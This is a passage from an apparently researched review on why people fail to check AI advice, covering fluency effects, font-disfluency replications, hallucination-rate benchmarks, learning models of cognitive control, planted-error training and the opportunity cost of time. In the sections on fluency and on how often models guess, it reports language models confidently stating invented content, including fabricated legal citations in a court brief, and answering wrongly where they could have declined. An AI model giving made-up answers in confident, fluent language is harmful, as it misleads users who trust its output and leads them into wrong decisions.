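Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, propose a similar mechanism. They draw on an older theory of persuasion, in which people judge a message by simple cues such as fluency unless they have the motivation and ability to examine its content. In six studies with 1,341 people, they developed a questionnaire on how critically people think when they use AI. People who scored higher checked AI output more often and in more ways, and were better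 at judging whether a chatbot's claims were true. But the studies did not vary the fluency of the text, so they don't show that fluency stops people with lower scores from checking.

### The feeling of rightness

Valerie Thompson, a psychologist at the University of Saskatchewan, and her colleagues developed a way to measure the second step. In experiments published in 2011, participants gave the first answer that came to mind on a reasoning problem and rated how right it felt. They could then reconsider it for as long as they liked. When the first answer felt right, they spent less time reconsidering it and were less likely to change it. Answers that came to mind quickly also tended to feel more right.

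This is close to what the expected value of control requires, since a feeling that arises early predicts how much effort follows. But the participants were judging their own answers rather than an AI's, and fluency was the ease of producing an answer rather than reading one. The results are also correlational. An easy problem could produce a quick answer, a strong feeling of rightness and little reconsideration without any of these causing the others. A better test would vary the fluency while keeping the problem the same.

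### The dispute over hard-to-read fonts

Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues tested this in 2007 by changing the font. They gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three math problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the problems in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 on average, while those who read them in a normal font solved 1.90. Alter and colleagues suggested that the students mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought harder.

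The result appeared in more than 130 academic articles and at least three bestselling books. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, then pooled the experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Among the 7,367 participants, those with the normal font averaged 1.43 correct answers and those with the hard-to-read font averaged 1.42. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the hard-to-read font ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit.

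That benefit came entirely from one problem, about machines that make widgets. With the difficult font, 16 of 20 students solved it, compared with 4 of 20 with the normal font. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so the normal-font group probably did unusually badly by chance.

Alter and Oppenheimer replied that the font might help only people able to benefit from more thought. Meyer and colleagues looked at 2,145 people who could solve all three problems once they knew that the tempting answers were wrong. Before the hint, they had solved an average of 2.46 problems with the normal font and 2.45 with the hard-to-read one. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit, regardless of how good people were with numbers.

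People still took slightly longer over the three problems when the font was difficult (53 seconds compared with 50), although they may have spent the extra time reading. In most of the experiments that Meyer and colleagues cite, difficult fonts also seemed to help people remember what they read. The evidence that they help with other kinds of reasoning is weak. One attempt to repeat a benefit for logic problems succeeded and four failed.

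The failed replications are a strong reason to doubt that making text harder to read makes people think harder. They are weaker evidence on whether a feeling of rightness reduces effort, because the font may never have changed that feeling. In a 2013 study, Thompson and colleagues found that people were just as confident in their answers with the difficult font. The replications therefore seem to have failed because the font had little effect on how right an answer felt, and there is little reason to expect people to check AI advice more if it came in an awkward typeface.

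### Longer and more confident answers

AI answers differ in length and wording much more than in legibility. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how length and wording affect people's confidence that an answer is right. The 301 participants read language models' answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

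In the first experiment, 122 people saw explanations in each model's usual style and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, a probability that they calculated from the model's output and did not show to participants. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% for guessing. The rate was 75% to 78% for the models' internal confidence and only 59% to 60% for people's estimates. The internal confidence therefore contained information about likely errors that the models' explanations did not convey.

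People also overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right. People used to better answers could have been too optimistic for that reason alone.

The second experiment avoids this problem by presenting the same questions with answers in different styles. Each of 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or close variations. Some answers had a long explanation, some a short one, and some only the statement of confidence, with median lengths of 115, 34 and 9 words for GPT-3.5.

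More confident wording made people more confident in the answer with all three models. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same measure as before, people scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical evidence favored there being no difference.

The effect of length fits the third step of the mechanism, since longer explanations lowered people's estimate of the chance of error without making that estimate more accurate. But fluency probably didn't cause this effect, because a 115-word explanation takes more work to read than a nine-word answer. Readers may have taken the length as a sign of knowledge, or found more reasons to agree. The effect of wording also differs from an effect of fluency, because "I am not sure" is explicit information about the answer, and people were right to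 use it when it was accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues did not measure whether people check less when they feel more confident, and participants had few ways to check. Those answering trivia questions were told not to look up the answers, and most of those answering multiple-choice questions lacked the necessary expertise. The multiple-choice group chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%, so they would have done slightly better by always choosing the model's answer.

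Steyvers and colleagues also used the second experiment to estimate what would happen if the wording of answers matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the cases where it did, such as hesitant answers with low internal confidence. People were then better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because people who doubted the model's answer seldom knew a better one. Matching the wording to the model's confidence would probably help more when readers can look something up, as in the experiment where people clicked more links on wrong answers after seeing which parts the model was uncertain about.

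### When fluency is a useful cue

Fluency is often a reasonable guide to how far to trust a human writer. A colleague who knows a subject can usually explain it clearly, while one who doesn't may hesitate, qualify what he says or leave gaps. Good writing also takes people time, which they are less likely to spend on something they haven't thought through.

How far a fluent answer should change someone's belief depends on how much more often right answers are fluent than wrong ones. By Bayes' rule:

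P(right | fluent) = P(fluent | right) × P(right) / [P(fluent | right) × P(right) + P(fluent | wrong) × P(wrong)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a colleague is right 80% of the time, and that 90% of his right answers are fluent but only 45% of his wrong answers are. A fluent answer from him then has an 89% chance of being right. If an AI is also right 80% of the time, but its wrong answers are fluent as often as its right ones, a fluent answer from it still has only an 80% chance of being right.

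A reader who judges the AI as she would judge her colleague will therefore estimate the chance of error at 11% instead of 20%. If the stakes and effort cost are the same as in the worked example, and she is able to catch any error, she will check at an intensity of 1.71 instead of 2.30. As a result, she will make the wrong decision 3.6% of the time instead of 2%.

Real language models come close to this example. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models can present invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, and describe a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly included six citations that a model had made up. An invented citation can look exactly like a real one, so rereading the brief more carefully would not necessarily have helped, and the lawyers would have needed to look up the cases.

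Bad writing can still be informative. If an explanation contradicts itself, at least one of its statements is wrong. But the absence of such problems is not good evidence that the answer is right, because the model would have written just as smoothly if the answer were wrong.

### How often models guess

A model could make its answers more informative by declining to answer when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark of factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. As defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is:

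wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer among the questions it fails to answer correctly. It differs from the share of all the model's answers that are wrong, which also depends on how much the model knows.

Leading models differ greatly on this measure. In late October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The other columns below are calculated from the models' rates and scores, and the last one excludes partial answers.

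| Model | Hallucination rate | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly | Share of definite answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly, but about one in five of its definite answers is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon answers fewer correctly and declines far more often, so when it does answer, that is good evidence that the answer is right. A reader who knew these figures would have much more reason to check Claude's answers than Gemini's, even if the writing were similar.

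A more accurate model does not necessarily have a lower hallucination rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy in November 2026 but a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50%. Before that, the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the benchmark (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Someone who learned how far to trust one model's answers could therefore be badly wrong about the next model's.

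The rates don't measure how often people get wrong answers in everyday use, because the benchmark consists of difficult recall questions and its makers removed those that had become too easy. The hallucination rate also counts a hesitant wrong answer the same as a confident one. If a model used hedged wording mainly when it was guessing, a high rate would be less harmful, because readers would have some warning about which answers to check.

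## Learning from feedback whether checking pays

Most people who use an AI at work will never look up its hallucination rate. They estimate it from the answers they get and from what happens when they check an answer or don't. Shenhav and colleagues' original theory of the expected value of control explains how a person's estimates determine how much effort she makes, but not how she forms those estimates.

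Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, added a theory of learning. They point out that people often lack the time to calculate the value of control, because control may have to stop an impulse before they act on it. They propose that people instead rely on a learned value of control, which is an estimate, based on experience, of how worthwhile effort is in situations with certain features.

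### How the estimate works

In simplified form, the equation is:

Learned value of control = c × (w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …) − cost(c)

Here c is the intensity of control and cost(c) is its effort cost. Each f stands for a feature of the situation and equals 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Each weight w is the person's estimate of how much a unit of control adds when that feature is present, and w₀ is her estimate of what control is worth in general. (The full equation also has terms for response time and for how good or bad the situation is regardless of control.)

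Suppose a physician asks an AI about drug doses. In this invented example, her general weight is 1 point, her weight for "the patient is a child" is 3, and her weight for "the answer cites the hospital's guideline" is −2. Before subtracting the effort it takes, a unit of checking then seems worth 4 points for a child, 2 for a child when the answer cites the guideline, and −1 for an adult when it does. By adding the weights, she can estimate the value of checking even for a combination she has never seen.

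After each outcome, the physician compares the result of her effort with what she expected and adjusts the weights. The more uncertain she is about a weight, the more she changes it. Lieder and colleagues predict that people will make more effort after control proves more rewarding or less demanding than they expected, and less effort after an automatic response does better than they expected. This implies that if the physician accepts an answer at a glance and all goes well, she will check slightly less next time.

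In the model, the person draws values for the weights at random from the range she considers plausible, rather than using her best estimates. She then picks the intensity that would be best if those values were true. When she has little experience, the range is wide, so she sometimes checks an AI that she thinks is probably reliable. As she gains experience, the range narrows and her choices vary less.

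### Evidence from five experiments

Lieder and colleagues tested the model on five published experiments in which people could learn where effort would pay.

| Task | What people could learn | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Find the letter T among rotated Ls | The T was always in a green circle | They found it faster with practice, and were slower when it could be in any circle |
| Name the ink of color words | Only two of the four ink colors earned money | They were faster and made fewer errors with those two |
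| Name the color of a square between two others | Correct answers earned a reward on a random quarter of trials | They concentrated harder after a reward on a trial with conflicting colors |
| Name the ink of color words | Some words usually conflicted with their ink | They handled conflict better with those words |
| Name the animal in a picture with a name printed over it | Some species usually had the wrong name | They handled wrong names better, even on new pictures of those species |

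The animal experiment is the most relevant to AI advice. Participants had never seen the new pictures, so they must have learned something about the species and not just about particular images. Similarly, someone who has caught an AI inventing legal citations may check its citations in a new case.

The model fitted the data better than two simpler models, one that repeats whatever worked last time and one that links each stimulus directly to past reward. But Lieder and colleagues were explaining existing results, and they adjusted several of the model's settings to fit four of the experiments. Some of its predictions were also imprecise. In the experiment with colored squares, the model predicted a difference of 7 milliseconds, but the difference in people was 27 milliseconds.

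Later work suggests that this kind of learning has limits. In *Selective reinforcement of conflict processing in the Stroop task*, Prével, Krebs and colleagues (2021) rewarded people selectively for trials with or without conflict. This changed how much conflict slowed them down, but in two of the three experiments the change appeared only in the first half of each block. The change lasted in the other experiment, but the researchers found no evidence that it carried over to test items.

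### Learning to make too much effort

People who estimate the value of control by adding up features should overestimate it in some cases. If two features each indicate that effort is worthwhile, someone who adds them up will expect effort to be even more worthwhile when both are present, which may be false. Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021) set up such a situation in *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*.

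Thirty people saw color words in conflicting ink and chose on each trial whether to name the ink or read the word. Only one response earned points, and participants had to learn which. During training, certain ink colors signaled that naming the ink would earn points, and so did certain words. Then these colors and words appeared together for the first time, as in the word "red" in blue ink, and now reading the word earned points. Reading is also easier, so people would have earned more by avoiding effort.

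Participants often named the ink anyway, more often than on comparison trials where reading also paid but neither feature had been linked to effort. The mistake was more common among people who kept seeing trials with just one of the features, where naming the ink still paid. They improved over 40 trials with the new combination but still made the mistake.

One result went against the original model. People who met more of the single-feature trials also named the ink more often on comparison trials that shared no word or color with them. Bustamante and colleagues could explain this by letting people learn the general weight, w₀, faster than the others. There were only ten people in each group, but the result suggests that people form an overall sense of whether effort pays, as well as a sense of where. (They may also come to value effort for its own sake, which is a different idea.)

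With AI advice, a general weight could also cause the opposite problem. Someone who uses an assistant mostly for easy questions will find that checking rarely helps. If that lowers her general weight, she may also check less when she asks the assistant a hard question, even though she learned little from the easy questions about whether checking helps with hard ones.

### Learning whether performance matters

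Frömer and colleagues told participants before each trial whether performance would determine the reward. In *Learning when effort matters* (Grahek, Frömer and colleagues, 2023), participants had to learn from feedback how likely this was. Forty people did the Stroop task while the chance that their performance determined the reward drifted between 10% and 90%. After each trial, one picture showed whether they had won and another showed whether performance or luck had decided the outcome. Every few trials, they rated how much their rewards depended on performance or how often they were being rewarded.

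The ratings followed a simple rule:

New estimate = old estimate + α × (feedback − old estimate)

Feedback is 1 if performance decided the reward and 0 if luck did, and α is the speed of learning. If α is 0.5 and a person starts at 0.5, her estimate rises to 0.75 after a trial that performance decided, then falls to 0.375 if luck decides the next one. The rule fitted best when α could differ between the two kinds of feedback. Trials up to five earlier still had some influence on the ratings.

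People tended to perform better when their estimate was higher. In a second study with 51 people, participants accumulated evidence faster when their estimates were higher, which suggests that they concentrated harder and did not just become more cautious. The researchers excluded 19 people whose estimates barely responded to feedback, so the sample is selective. They suspected that these people weren't paying attention, but some may have been slow to learn how much their performance mattered.

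Grahek and colleagues made learning as easy as they could by showing after every trial whether performance had counted. A physician with AI advice gets no such feedback. If a patient recovers, the physician can't tell from the outcome whether her check made a difference, whether the advice was right, or whether the patient would have recovered on either treatment.

Unstable conditions may slow learning further. *Environmental uncertainty shapes human effort learning* found that people who had to adjust their force in a physical task updated their expectations of effort more slowly when the requirements were noisy or kept changing. If the same holds for mental effort, releasing a new version of a model every few weeks would make it harder for people to learn when checking is worthwhile.

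### Why rare errors teach so little

Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, and a person who checks an answer always notices an error. The chance that 20 checks find no errors is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about two out of three people who check 20 answers will see no benefit from it. The remaining third will find 1.2 errors on average, an apparent error rate of 6%, which is three times the true rate. A person would need to check 149 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

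A mistaken belief that checking is pointless should last longer than a mistaken belief that it is worthwhile. Someone who overestimates the error rate keeps checking, so she collects more evidence and her estimate improves. Someone whose checks happened to find no errors may stop checking and so get no more evidence from it.

Real checks also miss errors and raise false alarms. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

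If someone with these rates used an AI that was wrong 2% of the time, she would catch about 9 of the 20 errors in 1,000 answers and object to 98 correct answers. More than nine in ten of her objections would be mistaken, but unless somebody told her which ones were right, she would think the AI was wrong about 11% of the time. False alarms can therefore make checking seem worthwhile when it isn't. Planted errors are only a rough guide to real ones, but the arithmetic is much the same for any fairly rare error.

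Noticing an error doesn't always change a decision either. The experts revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI's rating was wrong and 17% when it was right. Some experts may already have had the right rating and so had no reason to revise it.

### Learning from advice that nobody checks

People who don't check still form a view of the AI. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, gives a simple rule for how they might combine what they have heard about an AI with what they have seen:

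Perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + answers seen to be right) / (κ + answers seen)

The number κ is how many observations the stated reliability counts as. If a person hears that an AI is right 90% of the time and counts this as 10 observations, 40 correct answers in a row bring her estimate to (9 + 40) / 50, or 98%.

In the worked example on how much to check, checking stopped being worth the effort at 98%. So she starts by checking at an intensity of 1.61 and, after 40 correct answers, doesn't check at all. An error on the next answer would lower her estimate to 96% and raise her checking to 0.67. She would then need another 49 correct answers to stop checking again. If she gave the original statement three times the weight, she would need 120 correct answers to stop checking, instead of 40.

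Trattner's rule assumes that the person finds out after every answer whether it was right. With a 90% accurate AI, she would then see 40 correct answers in a row only about 1.5% of the time. But suppose she accepts 40 answers unchecked, four of them are wrong, and nobody has noticed the mistakes yet. If she treats the absence of complaints as evidence that the answers were right, her estimate of the AI's accuracy will also reach 98%. She will stop checking, and 10% of her decisions will be wrong.

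Delayed feedback makes this worse. A missed tumor may be discovered a year later, after the radiologist has read thousands of other scans, and she may never hear about it if the patient goes to another hospital. The experiments on learning are a poor guide here because participants in Grahek's and Bustamante's studies got feedback within seconds.

Biswas builds this asymmetry into a simulation. A simulated person who checks an answer learns whether it was right, partly right or wrong, but if she accepts it unchecked, she gets a weaker signal that tends to make the answer look better than it was. With a poor AI, her trust ended at 0.497 on a scale from 0 to 1 if she learned about it through checking, and at 0.534 if she didn't. This small difference follows from the assumption that unchecked answers look better than they are.

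### Using AI once and using it again

Experience might at least correct people's beliefs about how much work an AI saves. Yu and colleagues tested this in their third study, after finding that people expect AI to save far more time on simple tasks than it does. They randomly assigned 592 people to do two tasks with a chatbot, do two tasks alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Those who continued to the next stage then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot.

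Yu and colleagues found that people who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. Starting alone made no difference compared with starting with the questionnaire, so the gap seems to come from using AI and not from practice at working without it. People who had started with the chatbot also agreed less that working alone was faster. But those who chose the chatbot took about 7 seconds longer than those who didn't, and reported slightly more effort.

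One explanation is that people see only how long their chosen method takes. Someone who asks a chatbot to add two numbers never finds out how quickly she would have done it herself. Yu and colleagues also suggest that people carry on as they began out of inertia. The researchers measured the choices immediately, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts until the next day.

The study is about deciding whether to use AI, not whether to check it, and people don't have to get used to accepting advice as they do to opening a chatbot. But someone who accepts an answer without checking it never sees what a check would have shown, so the same lack of comparison could keep her from learning that checking is worth the effort.

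### What people learn from colleagues

Colleagues could fill the gap, since one person's check can warn everyone else. But when 400 people in Biswas's simulations shared their experiences of the AI, their levels of trust became more alike while average overreliance stayed at about 0.30. How well connected people were mattered only when they copied each other's opinions instead of learning from each other's results. In that case, well-connected people who began with little trust in the AI reduced overreliance slightly, from 0.299 to 0.272.

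Seeing other people's behavior had a much larger effect. Biswas added a bonus to the value of accepting an answer unchecked, in proportion to how many of a person's contacts had just done so:

Value of accepting = usual value + s × share of contacts who accepted unchecked

As s rose from zero to 0.6, the share of cases people checked fell from 29% to 0.2%, and overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52. This happened because each person who stopped checking made stopping look more normal to the next person, not because the AI or the people had become any worse.

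These results come from simulations, and the main one depends on a strong assumption about the size of the bonus. When s is 0.6 and all of a person's contacts accept advice without checking it, the bonus is worth more than half as much as a right answer. Biswas has no data on how large the bonus is in a real office, or on whether people can tell that their colleagues aren't checking. A physician who reads a colleague's notes, for example, sees the diagnosis but not how the colleague reached it.

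Biswas also tried to reverse the decline, in a simulation with a poor AI and hard tasks where people checked only 4% of the time. When they could see their contacts checking, they eventually checked everything. Cutting the effort of checking to a quarter raised the rate only to 12%. This comparison favors visibility, because Biswas made seeing others check more than three times as influential as seeing others accept. When seeing others check had less influence, checking recovered only partly.

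### What a check is worth beyond the case at hand

So far, a check has counted as worthwhile only if it corrected the person's current decision. But a check can also show her how good the AI is, which helps her decide how to treat its later answers. The original theory allows for this, because the value of an outcome includes the best expected value of control available afterwards.

In this invented example, a full check takes 4 points of effort and catches every error, and a wrong decision loses 100 points. A physician has a new AI system that she expects to use 500 times. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it is wrong in 2% of cases and a 20% chance that it is wrong in 10%, so on average she expects errors in 3.6% of cases. A check is therefore worth 3.6 points, less than the effort it takes, so if she considers one case at a time, she will never check.

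Suppose she checks the first 20 answers anyway, and continues to check only if she finds at least two errors. The 20 checks lose her 8 points on average. If the system is the worse one, there is a 61% chance that she will find at least two errors and go on to gain 6 points on each of the remaining 480 cases. If the system is the better one, there is a 6% chance that she will find at least two errors and go on to lose 2 points per case. Overall, the initial checks gain her about 296 points. Even with only 13 more cases to come, they would make up for the 8 points lost.

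Checking advice to learn how often a system is wrong makes the most sense when the system is new to the user and she will use it often, and less sense if she already knows the error rate or is about to change jobs. The value of learning also gives a reason for the random element in Lieder's model, since a person who occasionally makes more effort than seems worthwhile will find out if her estimate is wrong.

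Rats appear to make a similar investment. Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, trained 26 rats to tell two objects apart for water. Early on, when the rats were mostly guessing, they could have earned more by guessing quickly. They took their time instead, and one typical rat gave up over 20% of the reward available at that stage. Looking longer helped them learn faster, and according to the researchers' model, this roughly maximised their total reward across training. However, the rats were improving their own perception rather than judging an adviser's reliability.

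Checking AI advice can also keep a skill in practice, which is the main subject of Trattner's theory. The theory covers people who use an AI to help them judge whether a claim follows from its evidence, and who always read a correct explanation afterwards. Each time a person applies a rule to the evidence herself, such as asking whether a trial studied the right kind of people, she strengthens her memory of the rule, even if she gets the answer wrong. Reading the explanation without checking strengthens that memory much less.

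If that is right, an AI that never errs could leave people worse at judging claims on their own. In Trattner's simulations, simulated people checked 16% of claims when the AI was always right and they knew it. They checked 40% when the AI was always right but they had heard that it made errors, and 57% when it did make errors. Ninety days later, those with the fallible AI scored 3.6 percentage points higher without help than those with the perfect one. No experiment has tested this result. Its direction follows from the theory's assumptions, and its size varied a great deal with the settings.

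### Training with planted failures

If real errors are too rare to learn from, a trainer can plant others. Raising the error rate from 2% to 10% this way would cut the chance of finding no errors in 20 checks from 67% to 12%.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this by asking engineering students to look after the cabin air supply of a simulated spacecraft with an automated aid. The aid sounded an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. All the students heard that it could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults in training, and an experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute session. In the test that followed, the aid handled 11 of the 14 faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

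| | Warning only | Warning and planted misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute when no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

Experiencing failures therefore protected people much better than a warning did, but only until the first real failure. The students who had only been warned learned enough from missing that one fault to do almost as well as the others afterwards. Missing a fault does little harm in a simulation, but it might do serious harm with a real spacecraft or patient.

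The training had no effect on how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, and 74% of students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, split about equally between the two groups. Students who caught the error had looked at 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. In an earlier study described by Bahner and colleagues, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training, and students checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not keep a closer watch when no alarm was on.

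The learned value of control predicts this if "no alarm" and "a diagnosis on the screen" are separate features. Students learned that checking is worthwhile in the situation where the aid had failed, not that the aid was unreliable in general. So a hospital that trains physicians on missed findings should not expect them to become more careful about wrong findings. But the experiment had only 23 usable participants, so it could have missed a modest effect on how they treated diagnoses.

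A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. Planted failures may persuade people to look, but people may still not understand what they see. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes more pessimistically that simple practice does not overcome people's failure to monitor automation, and that training and instructions do not prevent them from following its mistakes. Bahner's results conflict with the review less than they may seem to, because the training reduced one kind of mistake without eliminating it and did not change the other.

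It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. They found that failures affected people more strongly than a run of good performance. By Trattner's rule, though, a long enough run of good performance would still erase the effect, so trainers would have to plant errors repeatedly.

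Which mistakes a trainer plants also matters. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate if it failed on an easy task than on a hard one. The paper's own experiment started from the prediction that errors on easy tasks would also discourage people from using AI more than errors on hard tasks would. If that prediction is right, a trainer who plants absurd mistakes may teach people to avoid the AI instead of checking it.

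Planted errors also make people overestimate how often the AI fails, unless someone tells them afterwards which errors were planted. In the worked example, a person who believes that a 98% accurate AI is right only 90% of the time will check at an intensity of 1.61 instead of zero. Her wrong decisions fall from 2% to 0.4%, but she puts in 3.2 points of effort to gain 1.6. Her employer or her patients may welcome the extra checking, since they bear most of the harm from a mistake.

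## Workload and the value of the time that checking takes

A physician who knows exactly how often an AI is wrong may still check its advice on a quiet morning and accept it without checking when the waiting room is full. The stakes and the difficulty of checking are the same, but when she is busy she has better uses for the time.

### Effort as a sign of better alternatives

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues based a theory of mental effort on this idea in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (2013). Cognitive control can serve only a few tasks at once, and the opportunity cost of using it for one task is the value of its next-best use. According to the theory, the unpleasant feeling of effort is how people experience this cost, and it pushes them to do something else. A tax return should therefore feel harder to someone whose friends are watching a film next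 door than to someone on a long train journey with nothing to read.

Many psychologists had explained flagging effort by a mental resource that runs down with use. A newer idea explains it by opportunity cost, the value of what a person gives up by carrying on. *The temporal dynamics of opportunity costs* later extended this idea to boredom and mental fatigue, treating both as signs of that cost.

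The main alternative is that control has an intrinsic cost, meaning that it is unpleasant whatever else a person could be doing. *The intrinsic cost of cognitive control* (2013), a commentary published alongside the theory, defends this view as simpler. It accepts that effort depends on motivation rather than a depleted resource, but objects to the emphasis on opportunity costs. One reason to agree is that people prefer the easier of two tasks even when both take the same time and pay equally.

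Bruyneel and Dewitte objected that weighing costs and benefits itself requires cognitive control, which is limited. If so, a physician with a long queue may be worst at judging whether a check is worthwhile when that judgment matters most. Braver (2013) warned that some of the theory's predictions may be untestable without methods from economics for measuring how much people would give up to avoid effort. For example, the next-best use of someone's attention could be planning dinner, and nobody else can see how much that is worth to her. Inferring effort costs from behavior raised a similar problem earlier.

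### When a check is worth the time

If time is the only cost, a person should check AI advice when:

stakes × chance that the AI is wrong × chance that she corrects the error > minutes needed × value of a minute

Suppose the stakes are 100 points, the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a half-minute check would let a user correct 80% of its errors. The check gains 100 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 points on average, so she should make it when a minute of her time is worth less than 8 points. If a minute is worth 6 points, the check takes time worth 3 points and she should make it. If a longer queue raises the value of a minute to 12 points, the check takes time worth 6 points and she should accept the advice without checking.

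The right-hand side can also include an intrinsic cost. The table shows the check's total cost and her best choice when the intrinsic cost is 2 points.

| Value of a minute | Only time counts | Only intrinsic cost counts | Both count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1, check | 2, check | 3, check |
| 6 points | 3, check | 2, check | 5, accept |
| 12 points | 6, accept | 2, check | 8, accept |

The length of the queue affects whether she checks only if time counts as well as the intrinsic cost. If time counts at all, she will stop checking once the queue is long enough, even though the AI and the check haven't changed.

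### What a minute is worth

When another case is always waiting, the value of a minute follows from how fast the person earns points. Suppose a case takes T minutes without a check and earns A points on average, while a check takes t more minutes and gains G more points. Checking every case earns more per minute than checking none if:

(A + G) / (T + t) > A / T

Multiplying out and simplifying gives:

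G / t > A / T

So a check is worth making when it gains more points per minute than the work as a whole. In the example, the check gains 4 points in half a minute, or 8 points a minute. If a right decision is worth 100 points and a wrong one nothing, accepting the AI's advice earns 95 points a case. She should therefore check when a case takes 20 minutes, because the work then earns 4.75 points a minute, but not when a case takes 10 minutes, because it then earns 9.5.

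An AI that saves time can therefore make checking its advice less worthwhile, even if the advice is no more accurate. If it cuts the time for a case from 20 minutes to 10 and her employer fills the saved time with more patients, each minute becomes worth twice as much. She then earns 9.5 points a minute if she skips the checks instead of 9.43, a gain of less than 1%, but her share of wrong decisions rises from 1% to 5%.

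Whether this is bad for patients depends on why her time is valuable. If she spends the saved minutes on someone with chest pain, patients may be better off overall. They are probably worse off if she is paid per case or wants to go home early.

### Experiments on average reward and effort

Otto and Daw (2019), in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, tested whether people put in less mental effort when their time is worth more. Before each trial, participants saw how much a correct answer would earn, from 1 to 100 cents. The amounts drifted up and down, and participants had 15 or 20 minutes to complete as many trials as they could. (Their actual bonuses were between $1 and $3.) Responding slowly therefore meant giving up more potential earnings when rewards were high.

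In the first experiment, 32 people judged which of two squares contained more dots. When the recent average reward was one standard deviation higher, they responded about 1% faster, and their odds of being right were about 13% lower. In the second experiment, 50 people pressed a left or right button according to a circle's color while ignoring which side of the screen it was on. They also became faster and less accurate when rewards were plentiful, and their accuracy fell more than their faster responses could explain.

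The third experiment had 33 participants, who switched between reporting a box's color and its pattern. Slower responses were no more accurate than faster ones, so hurrying should not have caused errors. Participants still made more errors when the average reward was high. Otto and Daw suggest that they withdrew effort by reflex, even though it did not help them. A physician with the same reflex might skip checks on a busy day even when the time saved is of no use.

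According to the theory, people should try harder when the current trial pays well compared with the recent average, but the amount on offer had no significant effect on speed or accuracy in any of the three experiments. By contrast, larger rewards made people respond faster in Frömer and colleagues' experiments.

Spronkers, Koolschijn and colleagues (2026), who included Otto and Daw, repeated the experiment with the colored circles in *Dissecting the contribution of recent reward versus recent performance history*. They registered their plans in advance and analysed data from 68 people. When the circle was on the misleading side, people again made more errors in periods of high reward, but they did not respond faster.

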